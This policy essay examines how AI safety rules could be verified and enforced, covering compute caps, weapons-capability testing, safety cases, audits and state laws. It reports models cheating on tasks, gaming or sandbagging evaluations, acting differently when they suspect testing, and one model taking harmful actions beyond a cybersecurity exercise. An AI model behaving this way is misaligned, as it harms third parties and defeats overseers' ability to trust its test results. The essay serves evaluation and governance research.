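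A fixed cap without an approval delay would store up less software progress, because developers could keep training new models at the permitted size. But they could still accumulate chips. If they bought enough to quadruple their available training compute each year, lifting the cap after two years would allow a run 16 times larger, which would add about 18 points.

According to *Cruxes for overhang*, a burst happens only if somebody reverses or evades the policy and progress can then largely catch up with where it would have been. Catching up may be difficult if researchers need large runs to develop better methods. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many software innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

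How well a compute allocation cap would prevent such a build-up depends on how heavily research relies on compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, cutting research compute to a quarter would slow progress by about 46%, but AI systems that tripled effective research labour would cancel almost all of that slowdown.

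METR tentatively attributes about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI assistance. Tadepalli puts the share below half, arguing that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. If Tadepalli is right, limits on research compute would slow software progress more than METR's estimate would imply.

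## Testing a model against a safety standard

Suppose a law prohibits AI models from substantially helping anyone build a biological weapon. Enforcing it takes five steps, and competent examiners can disagree at each one. An examiner has to choose which attacks to worry about, find a harmless task that resembles part of one, get the model to do that task as well as it can, decide what score is too high, and judge what the score means for the public.

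Anthropic followed these steps with its model Claude Mythos 5, using its own thresholds rather than legal ones. It published the results in June 2026 in the model's system card, a developer's description of a new model's abilities and risks.

### Choosing the threat

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known kinds of weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts that even a well-funded team would now need to develop a new kind of weapon.

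Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but concluded that it fell short of CB-2. Under the imagined law, an examiner worried about novices would therefore fail the model, while one worried about expert teams would pass it on the same evidence.

The word "substantially" also needs a baseline. Anthropic ran a virology trial for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and counted the critical failures in participants' work. jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview* reports that participants averaged 11.6 failures with only the internet, 6.5 with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview therefore cut failures by 63% compared with the internet, but by 34% compared with Opus 4.6. An examiner who asks what a release adds to the help people can already get would use the smaller figure.

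### Building a proxy task

Examiners can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they test abilities that a weapon-builder would need. Three of Anthropic's exercises for Mythos 5 relied on people working with the model:

| Exercise | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Design a defence against an invented crop disease | Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, for 16 hours | Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |
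| Plan a catastrophic biological attack on paper | Five teams of three | Teams reported moderate to high help at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps |
| Plan the use of a new chemical agent on paper | Seven chemists with the model, three with only the internet | Moderate help overall, and significantly more than the internet gave |

An examiner who relied on the crop exercise could conclude that Mythos 5 makes specialists unnecessary, which is close to the definition of CB-2, while one who relied on the attack plans could conclude that experts were still needed. Anthropic called the crop exercise the strongest sign of CB-2 capability from any single test. After weighing all the evidence, it judged the model too weak at open-ended ideas, and at recovering from critical errors, to replace most world-class experts.

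The crop exercise is also weak evidence on its own. All six teams had the model, so Anthropic didn't measure how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. If generalists and specialists were equally good, generalists would still take the top two places by chance one time in five.

Outside evaluators have published conflicting results for another requirement, that AI agents should not cheat on their tasks. Gray Swan, a security start-up, measured a cheating rate of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a researcher who posts as peralice (2026) measured about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 on different tasks. Under a legal limit of 5%, both models would pass on Gray Swan's tasks and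 fail on peralice's.

### Getting the model's best performance

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Anthropic ran many of its tests on a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5, without the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Even that version considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though Anthropic thinks this did not significantly affect its conclusions. The score also depends on the user. In the chemistry tests, the model was more useful to people who knew more chemistry and put more effort into elicitation.

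Outside reviewers disputed Anthropic's elicitation in its tests of the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1. One test compared the model with human specialists at analyzing and designing RNA sequences. The specialists had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens. *Review of the CB risk determination* estimates that the humans had 2 to 10 times more resources, and asks Anthropic to give the model more computing or show how its score changes with a larger budget. The reviewers still agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably did not cross CB-2. They were more troubled that the verdict relied on perhaps fewer than ten experts and that no third party had checked it.

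Failing to elicit a capability from a model does not prove that the model lacks it. If a model fails a task 20 times out of 20, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Even with a success rate of 1%, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. These figures apply only to the prompts, tools and budget that the examiner used, and a more skilled user might do better with others.

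The model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has compared ten methods for detecting it. A model that tries to sandbag may not succeed. Forkast reports that in one sandbagging test by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, the model tried to game the evaluation but completely misjudged what Apollo was measuring in about 70% of samples.

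A test can also be too easy to reveal a model's limits. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not find an upper bound on the model's abilities, and said it would need to develop more hard tasks. To rule out a capability, an examiner therefore needs a task the model fails, and good reason to think more time, better tools or a better prompt would not have changed the result.

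### Setting the pass mark

Anthropic defines CB-2 in words, without a score. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not cross it, but asked what number would have. In that model's biology exercise, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the reports without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. An examiner who failed any model that scored at least 5 out of 10 for feasibility would pass Mythos 5.2, while one who failed any model whose work would take people at least ten days to reproduce would fail it.

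Examiners also have to decide what to do when they are unsure. Anthropic found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5 had crossed CB-1, and treated it as if it had. It judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, but called this verdict "much less clear and obvious" than for earlier models. An examiner who treated doubt about CB-2 as Anthropic treated doubt about CB-1 might have failed the model. Because of its doubts, Anthropic restricted access to frontier biology research in the public version, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 again placed the model below CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

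People may still disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold when the test uses a number. In June, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for automating research, partly because it saw no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress that it could attribute to AI. In November, Mowshowitz cited METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic, which was close to double but too uncertain to show whether the pace had doubled. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 was still below the threshold, and Mowshowitz disagreed.

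Anthropic had revised the threshold in the meantime. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A developer can change a threshold it set itself, but it would have to persuade the regulator to change a legal standard.

### From a score to a risk

To get from test results to a level of risk, Anthropic also had to make assumptions about attackers. After Mythos 5, it judged the risk of a catastrophe from new weapons to be low, but higher than for any previous model and significantly uncertain. It thought a well-resourced state that tried hard might have a significant chance of getting the model without safeguards, for example by stealing its weights, but it did not believe such states were making this a priority. Another examiner who accepted every test result but doubted this assumption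 about states' priorities could find the risk unacceptable.

Baker and colleagues make the same point about international agreements. Inspectors might verify that a model scored below a set level on a risk test, but someone would still need a separate analysis to show that keeping models below that level addresses the danger.

UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI and Anthropic both investigated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. If the newer models had better training, they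 should also behave better in ordinary use, but if they recognised that they were being tested, the improvement might disappear after release.

### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is probably testing it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 96% of cases.

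That figure alone doesn't show that the model passed or failed. The model may have considered that it was being tested without concluding that it was, and if it considered this just as often with ordinary users, it would not be telling the two situations apart. The figure also doesn't show whether the suspicion changed the model's behavior. For the weapons requirement, evaluation awareness would matter mainly if the model deliberately did worse on biology tasks or refused requests it would otherwise answer.

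Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator uses tools that read the model's internal state, and a judge model scores how closely any sign of test awareness is tied to a choice the model made. The score was 6 or more out of 10 in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

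A small experiment by peralice estimated how much a model's behaviour changes when it is told about a test. On a task that tempted models to take a shortcut, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. If a regulator allowed a rate of 10%, Fable 5.2 would pass only when told about the benchmark. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

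Evaluation awareness weakens a good result more than a bad one, because a model has more reason to hide bad behaviour than to fake it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the incident and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it attacked were simulated, but gave invalid justifications for that belief. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says it thinks the situation is simulated.

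### What cheating rates show

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists, for each of 20 models, the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios use 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The rates run from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a file that another team was still using.

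A gap that wide is good evidence that the two models behave differently on these tasks. The rates don't measure how serious each violation was, and Gray Swan's ranking doesn't set a threshold for acceptable behavior. At 0.8%, an agent doing 1,000 similarly tempting tasks a day would cheat about eight times a day. A low rate also doesn't show that a model is unable to help with a weapon, because an honest model could still have that ability.

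Cheating can also distort a capability test by making a model look more able than it is. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating, so counting every pass would have overstated their ability by more than half. Earlier audits of a similar benchmark found far less cheating. The US standards agency NIST found it in 0.3% of logs, while Kouremetis found it in 37.1% of passes, though shares of logs and passes are not directly comparable.

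Asking the model doesn't solve the problem. UK AISI ran 475 cybersecurity tests on each of several models, and all of the models cheated. The rates included 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When UK AISI asked about the cheating afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

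### Confirming that the tested model is the deployed one

An outsider also needs to know that the company tested the model it sells and reported the real scores. Most of Anthropic's human-run tests used an earlier, helpful-only version of Mythos 5. The company expected this version to be broadly similar to the final model but did not compare the two directly. METR (2026) based its assessment of Mythos 5.2 on an early snapshot and finished its observations on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

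Scher and Thiergart propose checking this with trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that can keep a program and its data hidden even from the machine's owner. Nvidia's AI chips offer a version called Confidential Computing. A check could work like this:

1. The developer and the examiner agree on the code that will run the test.
2. The chip loads only that code and the model's weights. The examiner never sees the weights, and the developer never sees the test questions.
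3. The chip records a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the code and weights, and signs it together with the scores.
4. After release, the examiner asks the servers that handle customers' requests for the same fingerprint, and compares the two.

Step 4 would reveal a substituted model if the servers could not fake the fingerprint. Scher and Thiergart expect simple versions of the technology soon, but warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. They add that evaluation science is still young, so an authentic result might still provide little evidence about an important property of the model.

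The fingerprint also has to cover the model's safeguards. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A fingerprint of the weights would match for both, even though only Fable has the strong biology safeguards. Safeguards can also change after the test. In August, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, so that it would refuse less legitimate work, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). An examiner would need to fingerprint the filters and their settings, and repeat the comparison whenever the company updated them.

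Examiners have good reason to test a helpful-only version of a model, since a thief or a skilled user might strip out the released model's safeguards. The helpful-only version's fingerprint will never match the released model's, because the developer trained the two differently. So examiners could test the released version separately and ask for training records that show how closely the two are related.

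### Standards with numbers in them

The strongest counterargument is that some safety tests are repeatable and give clear results, so a regulator could write part of a safety standard as a number. Anthropic's virology trial produced a count of critical failures for each group. UK AISI timed how long its experts needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold improvement.

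Gray Swan's tracker already has a measure that fits the imagined law. For 54 models, it records how often a single attempt to get help with biological weapons gets past the model's safeguards. The rate is 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. If a legislature set a limit of 5%, anyone with the test could tell that Astra met it and Neon did not. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that they stay out of training data, which also makes it harder for a company to train its model to pass.

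Like a compute cap, such a numerical limit would leave an examiner little room to favour one company. But it covers only what the test measures. Someone who made 25 independent attempts, each with a 2.9% chance of success, would have a 52% chance of getting through at least once, so a limit on the success rate of single attempts may be too weak against a persistent user. The test also doesn't measure how useful the model's answers would be to someone who got through.

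The regulator would also have to keep changing the tests. Even with its hardest tasks, METR could not find the limit of Mythos 5's abilities, and a test that every new model passes no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones. For each new test, the regulator would have to reconsider the threat, task and pass mark, much as it would have to reset a compute cap when algorithms improved.

Numerical measures are easiest to use for safeguards, because an examiner can attack the system that customers use and count how many attacks succeed. They are harder to use for dangerous capabilities, because a low score may mean that the testers failed to draw out what the model can do. A standard could set a numerical minimum for the strength of safeguards and leave the judgement of overall risk to examiners, who would still have to decide whether a model with strong filters and uncertain abilities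 was safe enough to release.

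## Auditing a developer's safety case and procedures

An examiner can also audit the company that built the model, looking at its reasons for thinking the model is safe and how its staff behaved. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, says the New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Testing the model could not have revealed those warnings, but an auditor who could read the company's messages might have found them.

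### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a developer's structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil installations since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator must explain why the installation is safe, and the regulator looks for flaws in the explanation.

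The claim states what the developer wants to show, the evidence consists of test results and records, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Suppose a company makes this claim about a new chatbot: "Releasing the model to the public will not substantially help novices build biological weapons." Its argument is that a novice would need either to get dangerous answers from the public product or to steal a copy without filters, and that the company has blocked both routes. It supports the argument with three smaller claims:

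| Smaller claim | Evidence | Where a reviewer might attack |
|---|---|---|
| Filters stop nearly all dangerous requests | Hired testers got through in 1.5% of 2,000 attempts | The testers may be less skilled than real attackers |
| The company bans people who keep trying | In a drill, staff banned test accounts after 12 attempts | A banned user can open another account |
| Outsiders can't steal the weights | A security firm tried to break in and failed | A hostile state could spend far more on an attack |

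A reviewer can accept all the evidence and still reject the main claim. If attempts succeed independently, someone who makes 12 attempts has a 17% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer, and someone who opens five accounts and makes 60 attempts has a 60% chance. The company could reply that one dangerous answer is far from enough to build a weapon, but it would then need evidence of how much one answer helps.

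The reviewer would also look for routes that the argument leaves out. For example, a laboratory might have lawful access to a version with weaker filters, and somebody could steal the laboratory's password.

Anthropic's risk reports serve much the same purpose as a safety case, and METR has criticized both the evidence and the argument in one of them. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on AI that automates AI research and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought that a survey about model use provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR had also found in earlier research that people tend to answer such surveys inaccurately. The argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

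According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its reviewers saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of their questions. A reader with only the public report could have criticised the survey but not repeated the whole review.

A weak safety case can pass if the reviewer does not check it carefully. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry found that its safety case had missed serious dangers. The people preparing it had assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway, and the independent adviser had approved the work without checking it properly.

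### Following a procedure and having a good one

An auditor can check whether a company followed a procedure largely by counting. If the company promises to test every model before release, the auditor can list its models, compare test and release dates, and count the exceptions. To judge whether the procedure was adequate, the auditor must decide whether the tests could have revealed a danger, which raises all the problems of choosing threats, tasks and pass marks.

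Anthropic, for example, waits 14 days after training each model before letting it do research that would improve future models, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. An auditor with access to the company's logs could check this by comparing two dates, but would need to know what the company does in those 14 days to judge whether they are enough. Anthropic also delayed training its next model from November to January to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. An auditor could easily confirm the delay, but would have to inspect the security and alignment work to learn whether the delay helped.

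Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that rules can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that others can verify and independently audit. Their argument is most convincing for rules about procedures.

The table groups the main duties from three sets of rules for frontier developers. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they meet their duties under the AI Act.

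| Rules | What an auditor can check against records | What an auditor has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, review it yearly and post material changes within 30 days; publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Whether the company followed a vaguely worded framework; whether a statement about catastrophic risk is misleading; whether an event counts as a critical incident |
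| RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Much the same questions as in California |
| EU Code of Practice | Send the EU's AI Office a safety framework, and a report on each model by the time of its release; make a first report of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable; whether the safeguards are strong enough; whether a model is similar enough to a safe one to skip outside evaluation |

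Even checking whether a developer reported an incident on time requires judgement. Under SB 53, a critical incident can include a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. An auditor can count the days from discovery to report, but only after someone has decided that the deception meets that standard.

SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. Compliance is easy to audit if the framework is specific. For example, an auditor can check a commitment to have outside experts test each model for at least ten days, but can check almost nothing if the framework only promises "appropriate" testing. A developer that expects an audit therefore has a reason to write vaguely. It could also comply by following a precise but weak framework, because SB 53 sets no minimum quality for the safeguards.

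The New York legislature originally passed a stricter bill in June 2025. It would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have required someone to judge each model. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul replaced this rule with duties close to California's.

Of the three, the EU Code is the most demanding to audit, because a developer must decide that the risks are acceptable before going ahead. It also requires developers to define levels of risk in advance. An auditor can check that a company wrote down its limits before it saw the test results. This makes it harder to move a limit afterwards, but the limits may still be too generous.

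### California's first year

SB 53 requires companies to disclose how they manage risk and relies on the state to check those disclosures. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report led by Scott Singer, describes the law's purpose as producing evidence for later policy. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices.

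In the year after SB 53 passed, risks that had been hypothetical were documented. Ziosi and colleagues mention models that exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They consider the law a critical first step, but incomplete. They say California needs more capacity to evaluate models and assess developers, and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

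The first two gaps concern verification more than disclosure. A state can receive every report on time and still lack people who can tell whether a company's account is accurate. Ziosi and colleagues add that California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be, which will largely determine how much an auditor can check against records. The answers matter beyond California because New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

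### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of its text. Each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

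1. Internal controls monitor the model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether it hacks into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls are "operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running and auditing the controls, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

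The words "operating as intended" limit what the external auditor has to decide, because the company chooses what it intends. A filter designed to stop half of all dangerous requests would be operating as intended if it stopped half. An auditor could also call the design inadequate, but the accord does not require that finding.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the Trump administration's AI task force met the companies. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they agreed that by 31 December 2026 each company would set up an internal team to oversee the safety of its models, engage an outside auditor, and announce its plans for putting technical controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent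 board committee meet to review compliance.

An outsider could easily check whether a company has hired an auditor by the end of December. But the companies don't have to finish their minimum standards until a month later, so the auditor may start work before knowing what to audit against. Developers covered by SB 53 have at least published frameworks that an auditor could start from. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

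The accord requires the auditor to be independent, but its description of the third layer doesn't say how to establish independence or competence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, uses the subheading "Who audits the AI auditors?" Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance services and would benefit from a rule requiring accreditation, but the question still needs an answer.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord and called it only "a start". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and limits on the industry's overall pace. Companies would have to assess the risk each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the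 models, and the government could block any release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.

Amodei wanted this to be mandatory because he thought a single careless company could endanger the public even if all the others were careful. He also wanted a well-defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" about blocking models. Such a process could make officials give their reasons and let companies challenge them, but officials would still have to judge which risks were unacceptable.

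### Who does the checking

The auditors can be government staff, government-licensed private organisations, or evaluators embedded in the company. Companies can also hire their own auditors, as the accord's signatories have promised to do.

Government evaluators have so far depended largely on companies' cooperation. A June 2026 executive order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to advanced models before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The shorter period would remove most of the working time of testers who need several weeks to build new tasks and learn to get the best performance from a model.

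The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would rely on independent verification organisations. Licensing these organisations would give the government some control over who qualifies, which the accord lacks.

Embedded evaluators have similar access to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives them three jobs: checking that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess the alignment of finished models and the process that trains them. He cites the precedent of bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff.

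Anthropic started such an arrangement with METR in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. METR's pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September (METR, 2026), relied on much less access.

| Checker | Access | Staffing | Independence |
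|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluator before a release (METR on Mythos 5.1) | 10 business days of access to the model and its visible reasoning, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview | A small number of METR's own tests, to complement Anthropic's information | Unpaid; Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version |
| Embedded evaluator (METR at Anthropic) | Employee-like, on company equipment | Six people | Anthropic can require redactions, and METR can disclose that it did |
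| Government evaluator (June 2026 order) | 30 days before release, if the company agrees | Public employees | No need for the company's business, but answers to the administration |
| Licensed verification organisation (proposed) | Depends on the final law and licence | Private staff whose organisation must qualify | Needs a government licence |
| External auditor under the accord | The accord sets no minimum | The company decides whom to hire | "Independent", with no test of what that means |

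The embedded evaluators had the best access, but they needed the company's permission to publish some of what they saw. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help rival developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

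Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard to apply strictly to people who work on the company's computers and in its offices. Anthropic is also using SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, which reduces its reliance on METR's judgement. It was in early discussions with several others, including the AI company Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

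Finding enough experts may be difficult. If each of the accord's six signatories took on a team the size of METR's, together they would need 36 people who understood frontier models well enough to challenge the staff who build them. Shavit could estimate how many chip inspectors a verification scheme needs because their work would be much more uniform, but no similar estimate exists for reviewers of safety cases. The pool of experts also overlaps with the staff of the companies and agencies involved. Two people who wrote *Trust but Verify* have since moved, one to Anthropic and the other to the California office that receives incident reports, and one of the paper's advisers has moved to OpenAI.

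Before METR gained this access, its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to look beyond individual models. METR would assess each company as a whole for the risk of losing control of its AI and combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. Doing that for every leading developer would require similar access at each.

### How far assessors agree

A safety standard is easier to enforce if competent assessors reach the same verdict on the same evidence. The closest recent comparison comes from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. But Anthropic had concluded that the models had not crossed its early-warning threshold, while METR thought it plausible that they already had.

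The two organisations therefore agreed about the danger but not about the trigger. The trigger may matter more to a regulator, because a law would probably impose new duties once a threshold is crossed. Better access might not have settled the disagreement, since METR already had a private version of the risk report and extensive other non-public data. In its separate study of Anthropic's research speed, METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about how to combine it.

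Outside reviewers of the biology tests for Mythos 5.1 had also agreed with Anthropic's verdict while criticising the evidence for it. These cases suggest that experts can agree on a broad conclusion more easily than on its support, but they are weak evidence of independent agreement because the reviewers had read Anthropic's conclusion before reaching their own. A better test would be to give two teams the same evidence, hide each team's verdict from the other, and repeat this for many models.

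Forecasts of longer-term risk differ much more. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to close this eightfold gap. Assessors of a single model might agree more closely, because they have more specific evidence and don't have to forecast most of a century.

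A gap of that size would make a numerical limit on risk very hard to apply. As an example of a rule that third-party assessors could enforce, the AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to keep existential risk below 1% a month, a limit equivalent to about 11% a year. If one assessor estimated a company's risk at 0.35% a month and another at eight times as much, 2.8%, the company would comply by the first estimate but be at almost three times the limit by the second.

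## Proving a violation and penalising it

If two assessors' estimates of a company's risk differ eightfold, a regulator who penalises the company based on the higher estimate should expect the company to cite the lower one in court. Whether the court upholds the penalty depends partly on how lawmakers worded the company's legal duty.

Legal scholars distinguish rules, whose content lawmakers settle in advance, from standards, whose content a court or official supplies when judging a case. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) draws the distinction this way and uses speeding as an example. A rule might forbid driving above 55 miles per hour, and a standard might forbid driving at an excessive speed. Lawmakers writing the rule work out which speeds are dangerous once, before anyone drives, whereas under the standard each driver has to guess and a court decides afterwards. A compute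 cap is a rule in this sense, and a duty to keep risk acceptable is a standard.

Kaplow argues that the choice between rules and standards depends largely on how often the same situation comes up, because working out a rule's content in advance is expensive and is worthwhile only if many people then rely on it. Applied to AI, this argument partly favours standards, since few companies train frontier models and each model differs from the last. But a compute allocation cap would require a company's staff to classify every job on its chips, and if the definition of capabilities research were vague, they would have to repeat the same reasoning thousands of times.

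In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), the legal scholar Colin Diver identified three qualities a good rule needs. Its words should mean the same to everyone, it should be easy to apply, and it should produce the behaviour lawmakers want. He used airline pilots to illustrate how these qualities conflict. A law that retires pilots at 60 is clear and easy to apply, but it grounds healthy pilots of 61 and lets some unfit pilots of 59 keep flying. A ban on pilots who pose an unreasonable risk targets the right people, but pilots can't be sure whether it covers them. A formula that combined medical results with experience might be clear and well targeted, but it would take a lot of work to apply.

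A cap of 10^26 FLOP resembles the age limit for pilots, and "acceptable risk" resembles the ban on unreasonable risk. Effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better algorithms, resembles the formula. But a pilot's age is much easier to establish than a training run's compute. Honest estimates of the same run's compute can differ by a factor of 2.

### Notice, proof, appeal and time

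A developer can tell in advance whether a planned run would break a compute cap, so it can't fairly complain that it had no warning. Under a qualitative standard, it may learn what the law required only when the regulator finds against it. A cautious company will then do more than the law requires, while a bold one will risk relying on its own interpretation. Codes of practice reduce the uncertainty, but they do so by turning parts of the standard into rules.

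In a penalty case, the regulator normally has to prove the violation. For a cap, it must show how much compute the developer used. For a standard, it must show that the risk was unacceptable, and the developer will usually know more about the model than anyone the regulator can call as a witness. Licensing moves this burden to the developer, which must show that its model is safe before release. Compute could help prove a case under a standard. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that courts in injury lawsuits could treat a model's training compute as a sign that its developer should have foreseen the harm.

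On appeal, a developer accused of breaking a compute cap can dispute the measurement or argue that some of the compute was not used for training. A developer accused of failing a safety standard can dispute the choice of threat, the test, the effort to draw out the model's abilities, the pass mark and the assumptions about attackers, and can call an expert witness on each.

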